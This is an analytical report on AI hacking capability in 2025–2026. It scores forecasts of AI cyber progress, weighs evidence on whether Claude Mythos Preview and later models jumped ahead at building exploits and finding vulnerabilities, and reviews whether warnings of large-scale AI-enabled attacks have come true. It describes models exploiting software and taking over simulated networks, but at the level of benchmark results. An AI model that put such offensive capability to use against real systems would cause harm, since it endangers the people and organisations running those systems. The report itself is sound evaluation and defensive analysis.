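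The growth rate is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on who does the timing. Dean's forecast horizon grows fivefold during 2025 and sixfold during 2026, doubling about every 5.2 months in the first year and every 4.6 months in the second. These rates are close to what AISI measured ten months later.

### Were the *AI 2027* forecasts too fast?

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantities such as revenue and computing power were growing, on average, at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average would have been 75% if every prediction had counted equally. The graders thought AI was very strong at helping people hack, but they were unsure how well it could hack on its own. Within months, Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's simulated company network without help.

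The scenario's clearest overestimates of progress were in programming. It predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. The survey participants also predicted too high a score for the end of the year, 88%, when the result was about 81%.

Another of the scenario's programming forecasts was either on pace or far too fast, depending on which curve one uses. METR's 80% horizon for software tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

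Several of the scenario's staff also took part in the AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 and did especially well on Cybench. They did worst on tests of programming and AI research, where they expected more progress than occurred. These results could mean that they understood hacking unusually well, or that they expected fast progress everywhere and it happened to come in hacking.

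### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

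A few months' difference in doubling time soon adds up. Take Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. To project it forward, multiply it by 2 raised to the power of the number of months divided by the doubling time:

- with a doubling time of 8 months: 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes after a year
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months: 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes after a year

After two years, the same formula gives a task length of about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one. A two-hour task might be one stage of an attack, while a nine-hour task would take an expert more than a full working day.

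AISI wrote in May that its fitted curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so it would be unfair to count the eight-month doubling time as a failed forecast by AISI. But anyone who planned on that figure was using it as a forecast, and AI hacking ability grew faster than it implied.

The faster figure is fairly robust. When AISI left out any one model released before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the one-year horizon between about 84 and 122 minutes. METR's results for software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The starting date still matters, because developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in late 2024. Including the slower progress before then would lengthen the estimated doubling time.

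AISI could not tell how far the two newest models were above the trend, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. In May it said it was unclear whether these models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The Jakarta Post reports that by December AISI saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". That is a weaker claim than a forecast that the acceleration will continue, though many readers will probably take it as a forecast.

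### How quickly did rivals match Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter puzzles. AISI later reported three completions for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

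By these tests, Anthropic's minimum of six months was more than eight times too long. The forecast looks more accurate on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two companies' models. After combining about 15 sets of tests, Epoch AI found in June that the April version was still well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploit development.

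That lead did not last six months either, at least on one of the harder tests. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which was part of Epoch AI's comparison, so the company had caught up on that test within about five months. One perfect score doesn't prove that Astra matched Mythos Preview at every kind of exploit, but even the low end of Anthropic's range looks too long.

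Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 18 months would be more useful to defenders if it covered when attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. Attackers who want a model without such controls may have to wait for an open-weight one. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. By July 2026 AISI had measured a smaller gap, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps. Anthropic's forecast could therefore be more accurate for open-weight models than for OpenAI's.

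*AI 2027* also overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be. Its scenario put the leading developer three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project later put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A company that delays a dangerous model to give defenders time should probably plan on the shorter lead.

### A test that was supposed to last

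AISI forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but one did the first time the institute used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, according to Engadget. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, solved the range, as did GPT-6.2 Astra, so the forecast did not fail just because of one late release.

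The forecast might have been right without the configuration mistake and the missing Windows protection. But AISI knew the design better than any outsider and had tested many earlier models, so its surprise shows how hard these forecasts are to get right.

Success on a whole cyber range is especially hard to predict because it can jump from never to always between one model and the next, as it did here. A forecaster who looks only at completed runs sees no trend before the jump. Measuring how far each model gets would give more warning, and AISI already does this for The Last Ones.

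### Which forecasts get remembered?

These forecasts are a small sample, and their errors are not independent. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of each other in the spring of 2026. That one burst of progress exceeded AISI's trend, brought Cybench close to its maximum months before Dean expected, and undermined Anthropic's estimate of its own lead. Counting these as three separate failures would overstate how consistently forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

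Whether a forecast was right also affects whether people hear about it. AISI's expectation about Zero Energy made news because it was wrong, and a correct one would probably have attracted little attention. The survey rankings of the *AI 2027* staff have the opposite bias, because they include only people who agreed to publish their names, and anyone who did badly would have had less reason to agree.

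It is hard to find clear, dated forecasts that greatly overestimated how fast AI hacking ability would improve. The NCSC's estimate for novices may be one, but it concerned how much attackers would gain, not what the models could do. Perhaps few people made such forecasts, or perhaps they made them in talks, interviews and social media posts that everyone forgot when the predictions didn't come true. Including the missing forecasts would probably make the record look less one-sided, but nobody knows by how much.

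The same problem affects predictions of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that most past predictions were informal, had vague targets and were never systematically tracked. They cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

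Vague forecasts create a different problem, because no outcome can prove them wrong. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that "technical surprise is likely". It did not say what would be surprising or by when, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong, even if it looks wise after the events of 2026. A warning that something "could" happen is just as hard to disprove. Forecasters who give numbers and dates can be proved wrong, so a scorecard that leaves out vague forecasts will make the careful forecasters look worst.

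A late forecast can be accurate without showing much foresight. Nine people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered the question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, and their latest estimate, 82.6%, was almost exactly right. But people can update their answers on the site as new scores come out. An estimate from December would mostly reflect results that were already public, so it can't be compared with the survey's forecast from the start of the year.

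The forecasts about test scores and model releases mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The NCSC's claim that people would stay involved in advanced attacks has held up fairly well, as attackers did not hand whole operations over to models as quickly as the models improved. Predicting how soon criminals will use a new ability therefore requires a separate forecast of adoption, and those forecasts are rarer and harder to score.

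A good record over a year or two may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are accurate on short, well-defined questions may be poor at long-range, vaguer ones. Dean's forecasts for 2027 are an example. The scenario's hacking horizon rises from five hours in December 2026 to 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December, which is about a century of full-time work for the five-person team. That requires a doubling about every 24 days, five or six times as fast as in 2026. Dean bases this pace on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research a thousandfold by the end of 2027, which the Cybench results cannot test.

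## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump in hacking ability?

Claude Mythos Preview was the reason several forecasts proved too slow. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, called it a leap in hacking ability and declined to release it to the public. Sceptics called the announcement marketing. Security companies, researchers and software maintainers have since published enough evidence to test both views.

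Much of the dispute comes from conflating two skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them. A model could improve enormously at one and only slightly at the other. A company repairing its own code mainly needs to find vulnerabilities, while an attacker who starts from a flaw someone else published only needs to build the exploit.

### Anthropic's claims and Project Glasswing

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete,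 working exploit the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues thought its hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, other companies would probably produce similar ability just by making their models better at programming.

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. By June the project had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

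### A large advance in building exploits

The evidence for a jump is strongest for exploits. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, giving each model five attempts per flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) then reported results on two new academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which also start from known flaws.

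| Test | Software's usual protections | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox | Mostly removed | 181 of 250 attempts | 2 of 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | On | 21 of 41 flaws | None |
| ExploitGym | Off | 157 of 898 flaws | 15 of 898 flaws |

The Firefox result got the most coverage but is the weakest evidence of the three. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that Anthropic designed and ran the test, that nobody had independently repeated it, and that the test software lacked the barrier that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Anthropic also ran its own models on the two academic tests, but ExploitBench's creators checked the records of those runs and a program did the scoring.

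ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 abilities, which shows progress that a count of complete exploits would miss. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later models could get somewhat further, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next barrier. So the skill had started to develop before April, though the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was large.

### Seven months ahead of trend

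In June, Epoch AI combined published scores from about fifteen benchmarks into one index to see whether Mythos Preview had broken the trend. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI adapted its general method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. A simple average would not work because few models have been tested on every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others.

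Some scores needed adjusting first. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws it includes can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the old trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026 (July 2026 to May 2027).

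The two intervals overlap, so they don't prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5. ExploitBench compares the two models more directly. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security practitioner, Mythos Preview reached its highest tier on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, depending on the set-up, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

Sceptics often argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview and had caused no disaster. On 30 April Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. But AISI's comparison used the early version of Mythos Preview, and the essay adds that the tests sceptics cited mostly measured breaking into networks, solving puzzles or reproducing known bugs. GPT-5.5 may still have been the better choice for most security work, because it was much cheaper.

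Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from four sets of tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a test of stealing simulated cryptocurrency that Anthropic helped create. Recalculating the index without the cryptocurrency test would be a useful check, but AISI's tests, which Anthropic had no part in running, also show a lead. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the model is three months ahead of trend. These results are good evidence of a jump in exploit-building ability.

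### What was behind "thousands"?

Anthropic's best-known claim was that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. It extrapolated from the 198 reports by the model that security contractors had checked by hand, the only ones checked at the time. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

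The 198 reports in the sample may have been much better than the rest, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to human reviewers first. If the company had picked the reports at random, a sample of that size would make the 89% accurate to within about four or five percentage points. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly objects that nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output.

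Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), from 22 May, gave better figures. The model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 such serious flaws assumed that the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones.

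The people who maintain the software rated the flaws Claude found as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of findings in September. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be biased in favor of their own code, but they also know how people use it. In one case, Claude gave its highest rating to a flaw that the maintainers scored 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged login to exploit it.

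Garrity also noticed that the list contained more withdrawn reports (245) than fixed flaws (202), and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of findings were real. The list doesn't yet show whether the claim is true, because over 2,000 reports were still waiting for an outcome. Withdrawn reports made up about 9% of all entries, but more than half of those with a known outcome.

Anthropic was probably right that the model found thousands of real flaws, but the model clearly rated many of them as more serious than they were. Neither point shows a jump in the ability to find flaws, because that depends on how many earlier models would have found.

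### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, tested this on two of Anthropic's showcase examples. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight small or inexpensive models the relevant piece of code from FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small model explained it fully and another came close, but the rest missed important parts or got it wrong.

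These tests, which sceptics often cited, show less than many people claimed. AISLE had already picked out the code that contained the flaw, and in the OpenBSD test the question included a hint about the kind of mistake to look for. The models also didn't build or run an exploit, as Fort acknowledged.

After a reader asked whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed, AISLE gave six of them the repaired code three times each. Three models reported a vulnerability every time, and only one correctly called the code safe every time. A model that reports flaws everywhere will flag a real one when given the relevant code, but it would be nearly useless for searching an entire operating system.

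Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find it. None gave a fully correct answer in eight attempts per flaw, though GPT-5.4 partly explained the FreeBSD flaw twice. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function.

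This is a good reply to AISLE, but eight attempts are not many. A model with a 5% chance of spotting a flaw on each attempt would miss it all eight times about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times across OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and didn't say how often the model missed the famous bug. A fair comparison would give every model the same budget and count all misses and false alarms.

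AISLE's discoveries support its case better than its tests do. In June AISLE wrote that it and Anthropic had each received credit for three publicly listed FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. Nobody had told AISLE where its three were. But AISLE had spent about a year building a system of tools around its models, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a simple set-up and little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Mythos Preview may therefore have reduced the expertise needed to find flaws more than it increased the number that experts could find.

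In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". That claim goes further than the evidence. The practitioner's essay notes that Schneier had relied on AISLE's results and appears to be an adviser to the company. AISLE also gains if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's model, though Anthropic has at least as much to gain if they believe they do.

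### One low-severity flaw in curl

The sceptics' other main example was curl, a free tool for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Stenberg founded the project and still leads its development. In May someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

Curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. It decided that three others were false alarms and that the last was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. Epoch AI counted all four of these as false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype was mostly marketing and saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools.

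Curl was an unusually hard target. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for about a dozen vulnerabilities. Epoch AI suggested that these tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

The Mythos Preview scan found few flaws in curl, but many remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE had found several of them, including one that had been in the code since 2001, which the Mythos Preview scan must have missed. Still, that was a single scan of unknown cost, while many people searched curl over the following weeks, often with AI.

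Anthropic's tools had a similar problem in November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the company's free scanning service sent him 45 supposed vulnerabilities. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, and found that another 36 were real bugs but not security flaws. By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so this may not be a test of the Mythos models.

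By contrast, Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox is larger and more complicated than curl, so a model has far more places to look. Neither project is typical, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

### Better model or bigger budget?

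To look for a wider effect, Epoch AI also counted newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

A better model could explain the May figure, but so could more searching. The 21 organisations would have produced the same figure if they had searched 3.6 times as much with an older model that found flaws at the same rate as before, or twice as much with a model that found 1.8 times as many flaws per search.

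People almost certainly searched more for flaws. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use, OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak, and the publicity gave managers a reason to assign more staff. The number of published flaws rose when both the new model and the new money arrived, so the timing doesn't help show which caused the increase.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the resulting crashes by severity. With the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, a little over twice the roughly 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 caused.

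It was also more expensive. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, about five times the price for Opus models implied by Help Net Security and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If both models used similar numbers of tokens, one run of Mythos Preview would cost as much as five runs of Opus 4.6. Repeated runs often find the same flaws, but five runs of Opus 4.6 could well find as many mild crashes as one run of Mythos Preview. More runs would probably not have closed the gap in severe results, where Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Anthropic's figures therefore show a much clearer advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them for a given amount of money.

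Mythos Preview could also save people time. Stenberg said its report contained barely any false positives once he included the ordinary bugs, and Epoch AI thought the model's skill at building exploits helped it check that a flaw was real. However, the security company XBOW, an early user, found the model extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked its work.

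### What did later releases show?

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Selected defenders got the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5, but Anthropic blocked the public from using its Mythos-level hacking ability. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lack of a disaster after Fable 5's release is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

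Later models make it less likely that Mythos Preview was a fluke. Mythos Preview fully exploited about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that the old trend would not have reached even Mythos Preview's level until about November. One benchmark can't establish a new trend, and the estimate has a wide margin of error, but models seem to have kept getting better at building exploits rather than levelling off until the old trend caught up.

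Open-weight models followed within months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months.

On 29 October Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, had built working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Anthropic's Firefox test was different, so this result doesn't show that GLM 5.3 equalled Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at building exploits, and less than seven months later anyone could download a model that had built them for a major browser.

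## Have warnings of large-scale damage come true?

By early December 2026, no known AI-enabled attack had done the economy-wide damage that officials and investors had warned about. It is too early to call the warnings wrong because the most specific ones extend into 2027 and 2028, others have no clear deadline, and most of the statistics that could be used to test them still cover 2025.

### Which warnings can anyone score?

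The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May 2026 that attacks using advanced AI put global financial stability at risk. According to Geo News' *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026), the IMF's analysis suggested that losses from cyber incidents could strain funding and raise solvency concerns. Like other warnings about what "could" happen, this one is almost impossible to judge as right or wrong.

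The Five Eyes warning of 22 June was more urgent but hardly more specific. The US National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) gave a timeline of "months" but did not say how much damage would follow. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year. On that reading, the warning has largely come true, since by late October anyone could download GLM 5.3, which had built working exploits for Firefox. But that forecast is about ability, which may or may not lead to harm.

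On 13 November, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year".

Nine days later, in the Axios article *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. All of them expected attacks on businesses and critical infrastructure to be constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. The group included AI enthusiasts and fierce critics, so their agreement is striking. But people who read the same reports and talk to one another don't make independent forecasts. Most of these leaders also spoke privately, so nobody can hold them to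 what they said.

| Warning | What to expect | Deadline | Can anyone score it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | Frontier models transform attack and defence | "Months" | Only as a forecast of ability |
| Bridgewater, November 2026 | One-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack | 13 November 2027 | Yes, if people agree on what counts |
| Leaders interviewed by Axios, November 2026 | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | About 22 May 2028 | Yes, if people agree on a measure of disruption |

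Even if the outcome of Bridgewater's forecast is clear, a quiet year would be much weaker evidence against it than an attack would be for it. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of such an attack at 3%. If the year passes quietly, the sceptic gave that outcome a 97% chance and Bridgewater gave it 67%, which favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. If the attack happens, the result favours Bridgewater by about 11 to 1. An investor may also plan for a higher risk than it believes in, to be careful.

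### What the long-running figures show

Annual statistics take months to compile, so most of those available in December 2026 cover a period before Mythos Preview and before open-weight models became good at building exploits. They show what was already happening without such models, but not whether this year's warnings have come true.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has tracked the "time to exploit" since 2018, meaning the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it repairs. The earliest figures below come from the security company Duo, the 2023 figure from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

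| Period | Average time to exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average time from patch to attack can be negative because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its patch exists. For example, if they attack one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 10 days before and a third 19 days after, the average is −7 days. Prompt patching would still have protected people from the attack on the third flaw, so it can help even when the average is negative.

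The average also falls when attackers use a larger share of zero-days, even if they get no faster at exploiting flaws that already have a patch. Zero-days made up 70% of the exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, compared with 62% for 2021 and 2022. Attackers also got faster at exploiting patched flaws, so both changes contributed to that year's drop. In an earlier analysis, Google Cloud cautioned that the date of the first attack is often not public and that some attacks probably happened before anyone noticed. The true times may therefore be shorter.

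Most of the 70-day fall since 2018 (58 days) had happened by 2023, when AI models were of little use for building exploits. AI may be speeding attackers up now, but this series mostly shows that defenders already had serious trouble keeping up.

A yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company, gives a similar picture. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Flaws had overtaken stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon (2026) acknowledged that its data predated the latest frontier models, so the rise can't be attributed to them.

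Slow repairs are a better explanation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under active attack, down from 38%.

The change looks less dramatic in Mandiant's cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and that they had been the most common way in for six years running. The two companies found a similar share but disagree about whether it is new, perhaps because they see different victims. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of breaches to basic human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

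Ransomware payments barely changed in 2025. Chainalysis, a blockchain research company, counted about $820 million for the year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is about 1% more than the company's first estimate for 2024, which was $813 million. Chainalysis has since raised its 2024 figure to $892 million because it keeps discovering older payments. The 2025 count is 8% below that revised figure, but it could rise in the same way.

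Those totals stayed flat even though the number of claimed attacks grew by 50%. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* adds that the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.

Ransom payments are also a small part of the harm. A hospital that refuses to pay can still lose weeks of work, and many criminals steal without demanding a ransom. Garcia (2025) reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about four times what ransomware gangs collected.

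Insured losses would capture more of the damage, but the estimates are rough and include accidents. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million for the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, and direct losses of $5.4 billion to Fortune 500 companies from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty software update. Neither event involved an attacker, so a rise in insurers' losses would not by itself show that attacks were getting worse.

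### Early figures for 2026

Attar and Habib of Bridgewater tried to measure what happened next by collecting public disclosures, news coverage and company filings, then adjusting the counts for the usual reporting delays. They found that both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI had "skyrocketed". They also describe a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea, though these fell some way short of the system-wide trouble the IMF warned about.

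The adjustment matters most for the latest months, where the curve is steepest. If half of all incidents normally become public within a month, 100 known incidents would mean a total of 200. But if worried victims now report faster and 70% become public in that time, the total would be only about 143. The share attributed to AI is even less reliable, because by autumn both victims and journalists were quick to mention AI.

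Their count of zero-days is more convincing because it uses the US government's list of exploited flaws. The number has roughly doubled since the first open-weight models with serious hacking ability came out in the summer. But such counts varied widely even before AI could have had much effect. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 106 exploited zero-days in 2021 and 97 in 2023, which was over 50% more than in 2022. The recent doubling is a larger increase, but it covers only a few months.

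The earlier trend was also steep. According to Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025, as did "highly significant" incidents in Britain. Another 50% rise in 2026 would be bad news, but it would only continue the trend that preceded the newest models.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a string of well-known services failed, and many people wondered whether the predicted attacks had begun. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* gives these explanations for the main failures:

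| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix, among other causes |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded US flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | Some payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
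| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, including security patches |

The US government and the companies said they had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

The cluster of outages was probably the worst since August 2013, according to an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan reported in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Such a rare cluster is a reason to look for a common cause, but the 2013 outages show that a run this bad can happen without modern AI. Americans sent the tracking site Downdetector nearly six million reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. The week stood out more for the number of reports than for the number of services with problems, which was high but not a record.

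Many services depend on the same few cloud and payment companies, so a single mistake can look like many separate failures. In the autumn of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and the web security company Cloudflare all had major outages within about a month. Cloudflare's chief executive first suspected an attack, but the cause was a faulty file, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. But individual data centres have become more dependable, with outages per site declining for the fifth year in a row, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

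AI may plausibly have contributed indirectly to at least one of the November failures. It had recently helped people find serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not come back up as expected after this patching. A security team that would once have tested an update for weeks may now install it in days, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaw.

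Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had warned of this problem before the outages. In a letter quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*, he told governments to prepare for more flaws and faster patching, and said that these could cause operational trouble. If Clayton is right about the NSA, Bailey's warning is one of the few that have already come true, though on a small scale.

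VandeHei and Allen went further, writing that most of the November malfunctions appeared to come from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. The public explanations don't establish this, though it may turn out to be true. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, and JPMorgan Chase blamed an ordinary bug. Officials have linked only the NSA failure to the rush to patch.

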